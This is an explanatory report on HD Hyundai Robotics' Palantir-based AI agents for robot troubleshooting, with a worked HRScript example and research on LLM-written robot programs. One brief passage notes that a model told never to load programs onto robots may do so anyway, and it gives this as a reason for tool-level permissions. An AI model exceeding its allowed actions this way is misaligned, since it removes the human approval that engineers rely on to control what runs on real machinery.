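# HD Hyundai Robotics' 63 Percent Cut in Troubleshooting Time with Palantir AI Agents

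## What HD Hyundai Robotics announced

On 1 November 2026 HD Hyundai Robotics, a South Korean maker of industrial robots, announced that it now solves problems with its robots in 7.9 days on average, down from 21.5. The company credits the 63 percent reduction to AI agents, software that it developed with the American company Palantir Technologies and has used since August, as Lim reported in *HD Hyundai Robotics cuts troubleshooting time 63% with Palantir AI* (2026). It also expects the cost of programming robots to fall by more than 50 percent. 류 (2026), in *21일 걸리던 업무, 8일로…HD현대로보틱스·팔란티어 '피지컬AI' 고도화*, reported the time saving as already achieved and the cost saving as a forecast.

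Reporters described the 21.5 and 7.9 days slightly differently. Lim called them the average problem-solving time, while Ko (2026), in *HD Hyundai Robotics, Palantir to slash robot programming costs with AI*, wrote of the average time needed to complete tasks. The Korean accounts by 류 and by 홍 (2026), in *HD현대로보틱스, 팔란티어와 '피지컬 AI' 고도화*, are closer to Ko's, describing how long a piece of work takes once agents join the problem-solving process. None of the four reporters says how many problems the averages cover or when the company starts and stops counting, which limits how far anyone can trust the figure.

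Ahn Seong-hwan (spelled Sung-hwan in some newspapers), the company's chief technology officer, had presented the results shortly before in a keynote speech at Palantir's third Sovereignty Bootcamp in New York. Palantir runs these events for executives who want to use AI without losing control of their companies' data. It uses "sovereignty" to mean an organisation's control over its data and insights, the measurements its machines send back, and the AI models it trains. Palantir held the first bootcamp on 27 July 2026 and the second less than 30 days later, with speakers from Nvidia, Novartis, Cisco and NATO among others. About 450 executives from some 250 organisations have attended the three bootcamps.

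Palantir also uses the bootcamps to win business. It wrote in its release on the first two that they had helped it sign new customers faster. Ahn was therefore a customer speaking at a supplier's sales event, and Palantir's chief revenue officer, Ryan Taylor, said in the announcement that the two companies were working on projects "that can deliver measurable results in the short term". None of this makes the number wrong, but it explains why a company would present one short, striking average.

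### Robots, robot programs and AI agents

An industrial robot is usually a jointed mechanical arm fixed in place on a production line, with a tool such as a welding gun or gripper at its end. It repeats the same task by following a robot program, a stored list of movements, speeds, waits and signals. HD Hyundai Robotics calls the program file a job. In a program for welding a car door, the arm might move quickly to a position above the first weld, wait for the signal that a clamp has closed, move down slowly, weld, and go on to the next position. These positions are called taught points because an engineer has recorded them beforehand.

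Such a program works as long as the door is where it was when the engineer recorded the points, as it normally is in a car factory. It is much less useful in a shipyard. 류 (2026), in *피지컬 AI, 너 내 동료가 돼라…HD현대가 그리는 미래 조선소*, contrasts car factories with shipyards, where the large steel hull blocks differ in shape and position every time, the gap to be welded varies in width, and the equipment has to withstand wind, rain and dust.

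A robot can need troubleshooting even when nothing is broken. For example, it may weld two millimetres off target because a new batch of parts sits differently in the holder, or delay the whole line because its path between two points is longer than necessary. Fixing such problems means changing the robot's program. Ko says that until now, skilled engineers went to the site, watched the robot move, and repeatedly adjusted the order of its operations, its paths and its speeds. The company says this reliance on individual experience made the work hard to standardise.

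An AI agent is software that uses a language model to work through a task in several steps, looking up data and using tools. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, including computer code, in response to a request. A model on its own stops after one answer, so an agent includes other software that runs it repeatedly. The model can request a file, receive it, request a calculation on it, receive the result, and continue until it produces a final output.

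At HD Hyundai Robotics, the agents analyse existing robot programs and suggest improvements, which engineers then review and refine using their field knowledge. 홍 adds that the two companies have combined AI, simulation and the engineers' judgement in one workflow. The published description does not specify which language model the agents use, what data they can look up besides the programs, or when simulation is used.

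The company calls all this "physical AI", the industry's name for AI that perceives and acts in the physical world through robots or other machines. The label covers very different things. On 21 October 2026, at a trade fair in Daegu, HD Hyundai Robotics showed a two-armed robot with five-fingered hands that is meant to recognise its surroundings and generate its own movements, according to AFPBB News' *韓国HD現代ロボティクス、稼働率100％超…造船・重工業向けAIロボット開発へ* (2026). The troubleshooting agents, as the company describes them, help people improve programs that the robots then repeat. The 63 percent cut is in the time engineers spend troubleshooting, and it does not require the robots to have become more intelligent.

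### The two companies

HD Hyundai Robotics is part of HD Hyundai, a conglomerate that mainly builds ships and is separate from the car maker Hyundai Motor. HD Hyundai Robotics dates its robot business to 1984 and its first welding robot to 1987, and by 2018 it had made more than 50,000 industrial robots. The business was a division of the group's shipbuilder, Hyundai Heavy Industries, until 2017, when it split off and finished a plant in Daegu with capacity for 8,000 robots a year. It has been a stand-alone company since 2020. Besides making robots, it does engineering, installation, test runs and after-sales service, according to EtherCAT's *Hyundai Robotics*, a profile from an industrial networking association. The company therefore has to send someone when a robot it sold malfunctions.

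Between January and September 2026 the company made 6,540 robots, 43 percent more than in the whole of 2025. AFPBB News reports that it used 100.9 percent of its production capacity, up from 53 percent the year before. All but 51 of the robots were industrial; the rest handle flat display panels. Revenue for the nine months was 249.3 billion won, already above the total for 2025, yet the company made a net loss of about 4.4 billion won. That loss gives it an obvious interest in cheaper programming and shorter service calls. In October 2025 it raised 180 billion won from the state-owned Korea Development Bank and the investment firm KY PE, which it is spending partly on physical AI and partly on sales offices in America and Europe.

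Palantir, which Peter Thiel, Nathan Gettings and others founded in 2003, sells software that brings an organisation's scattered data together. Its older commercial product, Foundry, puts that data, analysts' models and input from ordinary users on one platform. The newer Artificial Intelligence Platform, or AIP, connects language models to the data. Reuters' *Palantir inks HD Hyundai deal worth hundreds of millions* explains that customers use the software to combine different sources of data and identify actions they could take. Palantir has long worked for American defence and intelligence agencies. Some of its government contracts have drawn protests, especially over its assistance to the Trump administration's immigration crackdown and to Israel during the war in Gaza, but the company says it is defending the West.

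About three quarters of Palantir's business was in the United States in the autumn of 2025, and its chief executive, Alex Karp, said in January 2026 that sales to companies elsewhere were not a focus. South Korea seems to be an exception. At the opening of a Palantir clothing shop in Seoul in October 2026, another executive called the country Palantir's strongest market outside the United States, both for commercial partners and for its following among the public, as 오 reported in *팔란티어 "한국, 미국 밖 최강 시장"…제조·국방 AI 공략(종합)* (2026).

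오 also reported Palantir's response to Korean customers' worry that using American software could let the US government access their data under American law. Palantir's head of AI architecture said that the company has no control over customers' data and that Korean customers can run the software on their own premises, in their own cloud, or in a cloud certified by the Korean government. A robot maker has good reason to raise this concern, because a welding robot's program in effect describes how a customer builds its product.

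### Seven years of Palantir software

The companies say their cooperation began in 2021 with HD Hyundai Oilbank, the group's oil refiner. That December, Palantir bought a stake in the refiner for $20 million. Oilbank planned a data platform for its Daesan complex that would merge more than 100 production management systems into one, according to KED Global's *Hyundai Heavy partners with Palantir for big data platform* (2022). Some of the November coverage nonetheless reads as if the partnership had just begun. Yonhap's *HD Hyundai Robotics partners with Palantir on AI solutions* (2026) opens by saying that the robot maker "has partnered" with Palantir to develop physical AI, and it omits the 63 percent figure.

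Infracore, a construction equipment maker that the group did not acquire until 2021, had started even earlier, developing a platform with Palantir in 2019. It used the platform to manage its parts supply, find sales opportunities and handle quality complaints from sites using its machines. The last use is similar to what HD Hyundai Robotics now does with its agents, since in both cases the manufacturer needs to find out why a customer's machine is not performing properly.

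The group and Palantir expanded their agreements in 2022. On 4 January, in Las Vegas, they signed a memorandum on data platforms for shipbuilding, offshore engineering, energy and industrial machinery. Bloomberg's *Palantir and Hyundai Heavy Industries Will Form Big Data Platform* valued that deal at more than $25 million. A contract for all three of the group's shipbuilders followed in September, after a pilot in the shipyards. Marine Link's *Digitalization* (2022) valued the contract at $20 million over five years. Teams in the pilot had used Foundry to improve ship designs and safety procedures and to check quality on production lines, according to The Maritime Executive's *Hyundai Heavy Industries Goes All-In for Big Data With Palantir* (2022).

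HD Hyundai, already a Palantir customer, completed a joint venture with the company on 11 January 2023 to offer Palantir's products in Korea on an exclusive basis. *Palantir and HD Hyundai Form Big Data Platform Joint Venture in Korea* (2023), a notice from Palantir's law firm, Cleary Gottlieb, lists businesses and government bodies as the intended customers. HD Hyundai therefore benefits from Palantir's good reputation among Korean buyers, which success stories from within the group help to build.

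The best-known of these claims is about shipbuilding, and its history is a reason to treat the robot figure with caution. In February 2025 HD Hyundai was using Foundry in its Future of Shipyard project, which it expected to finish by 2030. Ko (2025), in *HD Hyundai collaborates with Palantir, Siemens for AI-based shipbuilding*, gave the project's targets as 30 percent more productivity and 30 percent less building time. Less than a year later Dastin (2026), in *Palantir Inks Major Software Deal With Shipbuilding Giant HD Hyundai*, reported the companies' statement that HD Hyundai was already building ships around 30 percent faster with Palantir's software. The yards may have got most of the way to their target four years early, but neither article explains how anyone measured the gain.

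The partnership expanded to robotics on January 20, 2026, when Karp and HD Hyundai's chairman, Chung Kisun, agreed at the World Economic Forum in Davos to extend Palantir's software across the whole group. The companies' joint release listed electric systems, robotics and after-sales service for ships as the new areas, and HD Hyundai (2026) named HD Hyundai Robotics in its own release a day later. The partners also plan a joint Center of Excellence to train employees throughout the group in Foundry and AIP.

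A single anonymous source familiar with the matter told Reuters that the agreement was worth hundreds of millions of dollars to Palantir over several years. Palantir declined to comment on the terms. If the source is right, the deal is several times as large as the two 2022 contracts combined. But it covers the entire group, and nobody has published how much of it is for robotics.

According to the joint release, some of the companies that joined in January would be using Foundry and AIP for the first time, but it does not name them. If HD Hyundai Robotics was one of them, it went from first access to working agents in about seven months. The agents started in August, so the 7.9-day figure reflects at most three months of use.

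The two companies plan to hold regular steering committee meetings, where senior executives from both sides will set priorities and look for further uses with measurable results. Palantir also wants to connect HD Hyundai's robots to AIP and find new business in the combination. Taylor described this as a future step.

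## How engineers fix a robot problem by hand

An engineer who receives a complaint about a robot has to find the cause, change something, and show on the customer's production line that the change works. HD Hyundai Robotics has not published its service procedure or said how much of the original 21.5 days each step took. But its manuals, some published under its earlier name, Hyundai Robotics, describe the tools and checks available to the engineer. Most of the details below come from the manuals for its Hi6 controller, the cabinet of electronics that runs the robot program and drives the arm's motors. The engineer operates the controller from a teach pendant, a handheld screen with keys.

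In a fictional example, a robot lifts metal castings off a conveyor and places them one at a time in a drilling machine. The machine has two holders, so it can drill one casting while the robot loads the next, and it is ready for a new casting every 40 seconds. The robot's cycle time, the time it takes to complete its task once, is 46 seconds. Nothing is broken, but the line produces 78 castings an hour instead of 90, and the customer complains.

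### The complaint and the robot's records

The service office first needs to know which robot is involved and what happened. *1. Overview*, the introduction to the troubleshooting instructions for the older Hi5 controller, lists what customers should report: the robot and controller types, the date, the symptoms and error code, what they have already tried, the software version, and circumstances such as a power failure or a collision. If the report is incomplete, the office has to question the customer again, or the engineer may arrive without the right spare part. In the example, the customer can say only that the robot is slow.

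Engineers next check the robot's own records. When an error occurs, the Hi6 pendant displays an error code, a message and the time, and it keeps a history of errors and warnings. According to Hyundai Robotics' *2.5.2 Error Handling*, pressing the Help button shows the cause of the error and what to do about it. An inexperienced engineer can do much of the troubleshooting with this information when the robot has reported an error.

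Hyundai's manual for the much older Hi4 controller also describes a stop history, which records the time of each stop, the program and step the robot had reached, its joint positions, and which signals were on or off. This history can be more useful than an error code. For example, if operators keep stopping the robot at the same step with the same input off, the robot was probably waiting for a signal it didn't receive.

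An engineer may not need to visit the factory for any of this. HD Hyundai Robotics' *Application software* lists HRHistoryViewer, a PC program for viewing error and stop files, and HRWorkbench, another for managing and editing the files on a Hi6 controller over a network connection. An engineer can therefore study a robot's files at a desk if the customer shares them. In the example, though, the program is slow but works, so the files contain no errors or unusual stops, and the engineer has to travel to the factory.

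### Watching the robot and finding the cause

At the factory, the engineer watches the robot from outside its safety fence and times each part of the cycle. Hyundai Robotics' *Hi6 Robot Controller Operation Manual* lists monitoring screens on the pendant for the running program, the input and output signals, and the operating time. The engineer can use these to see, for example, whether the arm pauses because of a late signal or an instruction in the program.

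An engineer can watch the robot without disturbing production, but most tests interrupt it. The factory may allow the engineer inside the robot's safety fence only during a break or at the weekend, so an hour-long test can delay the fix by several days. The time needed after that depends largely on the kind of problem.

Hyundai Robotics' collaborative robots, which work alongside people, can lose communication between the safety controller and the mainboard. The remedy in the company's *E7001~E7066* is to restart the controller, check the cable, and replace the safety controller's board if the error persists. Engineers also find faults by replacing a suspect circuit board and, if the error remains, moving on to the motor and the wiring. Each attempt requires a part, and parts for old robots can be slow to arrive. The company normally supplies them for eight years after it discontinues a model,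 then on a limited basis for two more, and delivery times grow as the model ages.

A robot's program can cause what looks like a hardware fault. When an arm brakes hard or moves quickly downwards, its motors send energy back to the controller, where a resistor turns it into heat. If the resistor overheats, the engineer can slow the movement that triggers the overheating error and run the program again. If the error disappears, the resistor probably works and the program was overloading it.

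Wrong signals between machines are harder to trace, because the fault may be in either machine. The robot and its neighbours exchange on/off signals, such as "clamp closed", through input and output hardware in the controller. Hyundai Robotics' *6.1 FB Object* explains that a robot program reaches this hardware through ten blocks of signals. If the program checks input 3 but the clamp is wired to input 4, an engineer can correct the program in a minute. If the clamp's sensor is dead, somebody has to replace it. If the neighbouring machine sends its signal too late, the engineer may need help from the firm that programmed it, which means another appointment.

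A badly placed taught point makes the arm go to the same wrong position every time. The engineer usually fixes this in the program by moving the arm to the right position and recording it again. This works only if the right position stays the same. If a collision has shifted the part holder, new taught points work only until somebody moves the holder back, and if parts vary from batch to batch, no single position is right for all of them.

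The robot in the example has a program that works but is too slow, and engineers can usually fix this kind of problem just by changing the program. AI agents that analyse robot programs, as HD Hyundai Robotics says its own do, seem likely to help most with these problems, since they cannot make hardware repairs such as replacing a circuit board.

### Reading the job file

Engineers program the Hi6 in a language called HRScript and save the programs as .job files. The controller runs each program line by line. HRScript resembles Python and JavaScript but is simpler, according to Hyundai Robotics' *1.1 Introduction of HRScript*.

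In the example, the engineer notices that the robot pauses after releasing the casting and then returns to the conveyor slowly, in a high arc. These lines cause this behavior. The text after each # is a comment for human readers.

```
do2=0                                # open the gripper
delay 1.5                            # wait 1.5 seconds
move L,spd=400mm/sec,accu=0,tool=1   # point 1: outside the machine
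move L,spd=400mm/sec,accu=0,tool=1   # point 2
move L,spd=400mm/sec,accu=0,tool=1   # point 3
move L,spd=400mm/sec,accu=0,tool=1   # point 4: above the conveyor
```

The first line switches off output signal 2, which in this example opens the gripper. Hyundai Robotics' *Hi6 Robot Controller Manual* uses the same form, `do2=1`, to switch the signal on. The second line makes the robot wait for a fixed time. The Hi6 language has a `delay` statement for this, and this line follows the form Hyundai gives for the Hi4, with the time in seconds after the word.

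The remaining lines move the arm, and Hyundai Robotics' *5.4 move* explains their parts. The letter L moves the tip of the tool in a straight line, P coordinates the joints without keeping the tip on a straight line, and C moves the tip along an arc. The value after `spd` sets the speed, in millimetres per second, centimetres per minute, seconds or per cent. The number after `tool` identifies the tool at the end of the arm.

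The four `move` lines are identical apart from their comments, but they send the arm to four different places. When an engineer presses the Record button on the pendant, the controller stores the arm's current position with the new line as a "hidden pose". To see the position, the engineer has to place the cursor on the line and press the Property button. Someone reading only the visible text could not tell that the robot was taking a detour.

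The `accu` (accuracy) setting runs from 0 to 7 and is easy to misread because a higher number means less accuracy. At 0, the arm stops at the taught point before continuing. At higher values, it starts turning towards the next point early and rounds the corner, which generally saves time. The rounding is limited to half the length of the shorter of the two stretches that meet at the point, according to Hyundai Robotics' *2.3.1.4 Accuracy*.

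To see how much time the detour costs, suppose that points 1 to 4 are each one metre from the next, on a path that rises about 70 centimetres and comes down again. The direct distance from point 1 to point 4 is 2.4 metres. Suppose also that the arm speeds up and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. If it starts and ends at a standstill, a stretch of length *d* at speed *v* takes

*t* = *d*/*v* + *v*/*a*

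seconds, where *a* is the acceleration. The second term is the time lost in speeding up and braking. At 0.4 metres per second, one metre takes 2.5 + 0.2 = 2.7 seconds, so the three stretches take 8.1. Together with the fixed wait, that makes 9.6 of the robot's 46 seconds.

Before changing the program, the engineer still has to find out why it looks like this. After asking around, the engineer learns that the arm once had to pass over a parts rack between the machine and the conveyor. The factory removed the rack last year, so points 2 and 3 are no longer needed. The speed of 400 millimetres per second suits carrying a heavy casting, but whoever wrote the program apparently used it for the empty return as well. Nobody remembers where the 1.5 seconds came from.

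### Changing the program and trying it out

The engineer backs up the program and waits for a production stop. Hyundai Robotics' *2.1.1 Operation Method* describes how to move the arm by hand. The engineer checks that no people or obstacles are inside the fence, switches the pendant to manual mode, turns on the motors, and presses an enabling switch on the back of the pendant. Pressing the switch releases the motor brakes.

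There are two ways to shorten the wait. The engineer can reduce it to 1 second, then less, until the jaws no longer open in time, and then add a safety margin. Or the robot can wait for a signal instead:

```
wait di3,5,*grip_fault
```

This line makes the robot wait until input 3 comes on, which here means that a sensor has detected the open jaws. If the signal doesn't come within 5 seconds, the program jumps to the section `grip_fault`, which the engineer can program to raise an alarm. Hyundai Robotics' *3.2.4 wait* allows time limits from 0.1 to 60 seconds. Waiting for the signal is better if the gripper has a sensor, because the robot can then also detect when the jaws stick. Without one, the engineer has to order and wire a sensor or settle for a shorter fixed wait.

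Suppose there is a sensor and the jaws open in 0.4 seconds. The engineer replaces the wait, deletes points 2 and 3, and raises the speed of the return from point 1 to point 4 to 1,000 millimetres per second.

| Change | Time before | Time after | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the sensor instead of a fixed time | 1.5 s | 0.4 s | 1.1 s |
| Delete points 2 and 3 | 8.1 s | 6.2 s | 1.9 s |
| Return at 1,000 instead of 400 mm/s | 6.2 s | 2.9 s | 3.3 s |
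| All three | 9.6 s | 3.3 s | 6.3 s |

The calculated cycle time is now 39.7 seconds. The engineer could instead have kept points 2 and 3 and let the arm round the corners, starting up to 50 centimetres before each point. That would have saved less time, but it would make sense if the rack might be put back.

Engineers run the first trials slowly for safety. In manual mode the controller limits the arm's speed. Hyundai Robotics' *2.1.2 Operation Speed Adjustment* gives the example of a movement programmed at 1,000 millimetres per second that runs at 250. At that speed the new return would take 9.7 seconds, longer than the old one takes in production, so engineers can check whether the arm clears the machine but not whether the robot meets its 40-second target.

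Testing a program step by step can mislead the engineer about the arm's path. The Hi6 can run a program one line at a time, one step at a time, or through to the end. When it runs by line or by step, the arm goes to every taught point instead of rounding corners, according to Hyundai Robotics' *2.1.3 Step Forward/Backward*. An arm that clears an obstacle in a step-by-step trial could therefore hit that obstacle in production, when it cuts the corner. To see the production path, the engineer has to run the program through to the end.

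Another setting controls how the robot handles signals during the trial. The engineer can switch them off to check only the path, but the robot then stops coordinating with the machines around it. Otherwise, the robot can carry out all the commands in the program, or only those that wait for an input.

The engineer then switches to automatic mode and raises the speed in stages. Hyundai Robotics' *2.2.2 Operation Speed Adjustment* describes a percentage setting that slows the whole program without changing its lines. At 50 per cent, the new return runs at 500 millimetres per second. Some problems appear only near full speed. In the example, the gripper's loose air hose swings out and strikes the frame of the machine's door. The engineer clips the hose to the arm, but by then the production stop is over and the next trial has to wait a week.

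HD Hyundai Robotics also sells HRSpace, offline programming software that lets engineers write a program and test it on a computer model of the workplace. This can replace some of these trials, but the model would have to include the air hose to predict this collision.

### Handover

On the second attempt, the robot reaches 39.7 seconds. The engineer then lets it load castings long enough to check that they sit properly in their holders and that the drilling machine keeps up. The engineer saves a copy of the new program, tells the operators what has changed, and asks the customer to accept the result.

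The problem took 12 days to solve if the complaint came in on a Monday, the engineer visited that Thursday, and the two production stops fell on that Saturday and the next. The engineer was at the factory on only three of those days. The time that faster programming can save in such a case depends on how much of the waiting it removes.

### Why the work is hard to standardise

HD Hyundai Robotics blames the difficulty on the repeated adjustments engineers have to make on site, 류 reported. Some of the work is already standard. An error code leads every engineer to the same help text, and the company's RoboCare software automatically checks settings, taught movements and history that affect a robot's working life. Adjusting a working program is different because several results are usually acceptable.

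In the example, another engineer might delete the same two points, shorten the fixed wait to 1 second, and set the return speed to 1,200 millimetres per second. The return would then take 2.6 seconds and the whole cycle exactly 40 seconds. Both engineers would have met the target. But the second version would work the arm harder and would not detect a stuck gripper, and comparing cycle times would not reveal either drawback.

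The robot's files also lack much of the necessary knowledge. The engineer learned about the rack from people at the factory and about the hose from a failed trial. The next factory will have different obstacles, so a rule such as "delete high points on the way back" would eventually make an arm hit something. An experienced engineer knows what to ask and which movements to distrust, and a colleague cannot learn this from the finished program.

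Better records would help with part of this, even without AI. HRScript allows comments, and a note that points 2 and 3 were there to avoid the rack would have saved the engineer from asking.

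## How AI agents read robot data and propose changes

HD Hyundai Robotics has said very little about how its AI agents work. It has not named the language model, said whether the agents read error histories and old repair reports as well as robot programs, or explained what they may do without a person's approval.

The company says that agents suggest changes and engineers refine them. Engineers evidently decide what goes into the robot, although the agents might handle smaller tasks alone, such as opening a case or running a calculation. Agents can analyse a program only if somebody has copied it to a place the software can reach, so the company must have gathered at least some of its customers' job files. Palantir describes connecting the robots to its AI platform, AIP, as a future step, so the agents probably work on copies of the programs for now, with no direct connection to running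 robots.

Palantir's public documentation shows how a customer could build a system like this. The fictional example below continues with the casting robot that takes 46 seconds instead of 40. HD Hyundai Robotics may have built its system differently.

### From scattered files to linked records

The facts about the casting robot are in several places. The service office has the complaint, the controller has the current job file, and an engineer's laptop may have an older copy. Reports on past repairs and the gripper's parts list are in two other systems. An experienced employee knows where to look, but a language model has only the text that other software passes to it, so somebody first has to connect these sources.

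Foundry, Palantir's data platform, organizes a company's data in two layers, according to Palantir's *Foundry platform summary for LLMs*, a guide for AI agents that help people use the platform. The data layer brings in tables and files from the company's other systems. The object layer, or ontology, maps them to real-world things, such as robots and repairs.

Engineers can add robot data to the data layer by uploading a backup of the robot's program after each visit. The robot could also send data itself, since Hyundai Robotics' *Hi6 Robot Controller Function Manual* lists commands for communicating over a network, including by HTTP, the protocol web browsers use. That would keep the records up to date, but the factory would have to let the robot communicate with an outside computer, and it may refuse for security reasons.

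Palantir's *Core concepts* explains the ontology by comparing it with ordinary tables. An object type, such as "robot", is like a table. Each object, such as the casting robot, is like a row, and each property is like a column. Link types define how objects relate to each other, and action types define how users may change them. A robot maker's service department might start with an ontology like this:

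| Object type | Properties | Links |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | Serial number, model, controller, gripper, customer | Its programs and problems |
| Program | Job file, version, date | The robot that runs it |
| Problem | Symptom, error code, opening and closing dates | The robot and the repair |
| Repair | Cause, change, result, engineer | The problem and the program version |

The links reduce how much the agent has to guess. A repair report may call the robot "loader 2", while the job file's name is only a number. Once someone has linked both to the same robot, an agent can find that robot's current program and earlier repairs. A wrong link is dangerous because the agent would analyse another robot's program and its proposal would look just as convincing.

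Palantir's *The Ontology system* compares objects to nouns and actions to verbs. In the example, one action could be "propose a program change", which saves a new proposal and links it to the program without changing the job file. Another action, "approve a proposal", could be open only to engineers.

### Tools and permissions

A developer builds the agent by choosing a language model, writing instructions for it and deciding which tools it may use. Palantir's *Pro-code agents* describes how to do this in code, with developer kits from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Palantir's *AIP Chatbot Studio* describes another way to build interactive assistants, which Palantir also called agents until it renamed them chatbots. The "agents" in HD Hyundai Robotics' announcement could be either kind.

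Palantir customers can pick from the language models available to their organisation, according to a reply in *AIP Agent studio tutorial*, a thread on Palantir's user forum. Knowing that HD Hyundai Robotics uses Palantir therefore isn't enough to identify the model behind its agents. The same reply warns that an agent's performance depends on a clean ontology with self-explanatory names and descriptions. A property name like "Status 2" doesn't describe what the property records.

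Palantir's *Tools* lists six types of tool that a model can call, including these four:

- An object query looks up robots, programs or repairs and follows the links between them.
- A function runs a calculation or other code.
- An action changes something in the ontology.
- A request for clarification pauses the agent until the user has answered a question.

Functions make the agent's calculations dependable. To work out how long a movement takes, the model can pass the distance and speed to a function that applies the engineer's formula, rather than generating its own estimate. The same inputs then always give the same answer, and people need to check the formula only once.

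The developer also limits what the agent can access. Palantir says agents get their access rights from either a human user or a project. An action can run automatically or only after the user confirms it. If it needs confirmation, the agent fills in the details and the user accepts or rejects them, according to a reply to AryanThadani02 in *How does an Action Type Tool work in Palantir AIP?*

Such limits are more reliable than instructions. A model instructed never to load a program onto a robot may do so anyway, but it cannot if the agent has no tool for loading programs.

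### From complaint to proposal

The service office enters the customer's complaint as a new problem, without an error code, and links it to the casting robot. This entry starts the agent, which looks up the robot's controller, gripper and current job file.

The agent then searches for similar cases. *Industrial Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agents in manufacturing, describes a related use in which software answers maintenance questions from manuals and past work orders. Old cases are easy to filter by controller and task, but engineers use different words for the same symptom, such as "slow" or "cannot keep up with the line". Software can match these descriptions by turning each one into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning, and returning the cases with the closest lists.

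In the example, the agent finds four closed cases of robots that loaded machines too slowly. In three of them, an engineer had replaced a fixed wait with a sensor signal. In the fourth, the program was fine, but the neighbouring machine was sending its signal late.

Next, the agent reads the job file and sees that, after the gripper opens, the robot waits a fixed 1.5 seconds and makes four movements at 400 millimetres per second. Because the taught points are hidden poses, the agent can find the detour only if the copy in Foundry includes their positions in a form that a function can read. The function can then calculate that points 2 and 3 lie about 70 centimetres above the direct path from point 1 to point 4.

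The agent now has four possible causes: the fixed wait, the detour, the slow return and a late signal from the drilling machine. It can use the job file to estimate how much time the first three add, but the file doesn't show when the drilling machine sends its signals. The customer says that the machine is ready every 40 seconds, which is evidence against a late signal, but only a record of the signal times could confirm or rule it out. A well-designed agent would therefore rank the late signal last and mark it as unchecked.

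Some agents might also give each cause a probability, such as 80 percent. Engineers shouldn't treat that figure as a measurement, because the model generates it in the same way as the rest of its text unless the developer has supplied a function that calculates it from past cases.

Before proposing to delete points 2 and 3, the agent has to find out why somebody taught them. It uses the clarification tool to ask the engineer whether the arm must pass over anything on its way to the conveyor. The engineer phones the factory and learns that the arm used to pass over a parts rack, which is no longer there. Without the tool, the agent would have had to keep the points or assume that nothing was in the way.

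The agent then writes its version of the program:

```
do2=0                                # open the gripper
wait di3,5,*grip_fault               # wait up to 5 seconds for open jaws
move L,spd=400mm/sec,accu=0,tool=1   # point 1: outside the machine
move L,spd=700mm/sec,accu=0,tool=1   # point 4: above the conveyor
```

It knows about input 3 because the robot's record in the ontology lists a sensor for the open jaws. The agent also adds the `grip_fault` section that the `wait` line needs, which stops the robot and raises an alarm. It submits the new lines with a reason and an estimate for each change:

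| Proposed change | Reason | Estimated saving |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the sensor instead of a fixed time | The gripper has a sensor, and three earlier repairs made the same change | 1.5 s |
| Delete points 2 and 3 | They lie above the direct path, and the rack is gone | 2.0 s |
| Return at 700 instead of 400 mm/s | The gripper is empty | 2.5 s |
| All three | | 6.0 s |

This would bring the cycle time down to exactly 40 seconds. The agent rounded its estimates to the nearest half-second and chose the lowest round-number speed that meets the target. The engineer who solved the problem by hand chose 1,000 millimetres per second, which strains the arm more but leaves some time to spare.

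The engineer can check each reason given for the proposal. For example, the records of the three earlier repairs might show that one involved a different kind of gripper. Palantir also offers a button that displays the model's reasoning. This can help the engineer find where an analysis went wrong, but a link to an actual repair record is better evidence than a fluent explanation.

Saving the proposal can leave a record for later cases. Palantir's *Action log* describes a feature that stores who carried out an action, when, and which objects it changed. Users can add other details, such as the values entered. The log omits failed submissions, changes made outside of actions, and anything that happened before the log was switched on.

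These gaps affect what an agent can learn from old cases. If an engineer rejects a proposal by just closing the window, the log doesn't record the rejection. The developer would have to add an action for rejecting proposals, with a field for the reason. If an engineer changes the program on the robot's pendant without uploading the new version, the next agent will analyse a program that the robot no longer runs.

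### How well language models change and write robot programs

The casting robot's program needs only small changes, and a study from Germany suggests that language models handle such changes well. For *Utilizing LLMs for Industrial Process Automation*, Fares and Herbold (2025) worked with AKE Technologies, which builds production systems. They gave the model Llama 3.1 70B existing movement routines in RAPID, the programming language for ABB's robots, along with AKE's coding rules and a few examples. The model had to change one setting, such as speed, throughout a routine, insert an extra movement, or reverse the routine so that the robot retraced its path.

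The researchers tested 1,720 routines and let the model try each task ten times. With English instructions, at least one attempt was correct for 99 percent of the routines when changing a setting, 92 percent when inserting a movement and 84 percent when reversing a routine. All ten attempts were correct for only 74, 40 and 53 percent. An agent that tries only once would have a success rate between these two sets of figures. Fares and Herbold used a program with fixed rules to detect wrong attempts, which is practical for simple routines at a company with strict coding standards.

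The mistakes were often small. If a position had a long name, the model sometimes changed the speed setting to match it. When it inserted a movement, it sometimes also changed an existing line or added lines nobody had requested. When it reversed a routine, it made mistakes around the robot's home position, where AKE has special rules for leaving and returning. An engineer could easily overlook an unwanted speed change in a long program, so a proposal should show every line that differs from the old version.

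AKE's developers doubted that such simple rewrites would save them much time, because they still had to decide what to change. HD Hyundai Robotics' agents are supposed to help with that decision. In *Utilizing LLMs for Industrial Process Automation* (2026), a follow-up with the same main title, the researchers plan to give the model similar examples from earlier projects.

Writing a whole program is harder, especially in a language that only one manufacturer uses. In *Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) first had a language model write five programs in RAPID, ABB's programming language, from only a description of the task. All five looked complete, but only one passed a check of its content. The others contained mistakes such as `DIRead` and `DInput`, which look like commands for reading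 an input signal but don't exist in RAPID.

The researchers then let the software search ABB's manual and 106 working programs from a vehicle manufacturer and add the relevant passages to the model's instructions. All 21 programs written this way had a valid structure. Four of the ten programs reviewed from the full system still needed correction, for instance because a tool was missing or the robot moved too fast. The samples are small, but the results are a good reason to give an agent the manual rather than rely on what the model learned in training.

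HRScript probably presents the same difficulty. It resembles Python, which language models write very well, so a model might use a Python command that HRScript lacks. For example, an agent could write `time.sleep(1.5)` where the Hi6 needs `delay`. A syntax check should catch such mistakes before anyone takes the program to the factory.

Valid programs that do the wrong thing are harder to catch. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026) tested eight models on 301 tasks for programmable logic controllers, the industrial computers that control equipment such as conveyors and clamps. The share of programs that behaved correctly was 11.9 percentage points lower than the share that compiled, or could be translated into a form the controller can run.

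Such controllers read their inputs, run their program and set their outputs in a fast, repeating cycle. Some faulty programs produced a wrong signal only briefly, so the researchers missed 22 percent of the 157 failures they examined when they checked every fifth cycle instead of every cycle. One method generated several versions of each program, repaired them using the compiler's error messages and tested how they behaved. It raised the success rate from 74.6 to 83.3 percent. Generating more than five versions cost more without improving the result.

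In the casting robot's program, a mistake of this kind could be a single wrong digit. `wait di4` is as valid as `wait di3`, but if input 4 has nothing to do with the gripper, the robot may stop after five seconds and report stuck jaws. Worse, if input 4 is always on, the robot will pull away before the jaws have opened.

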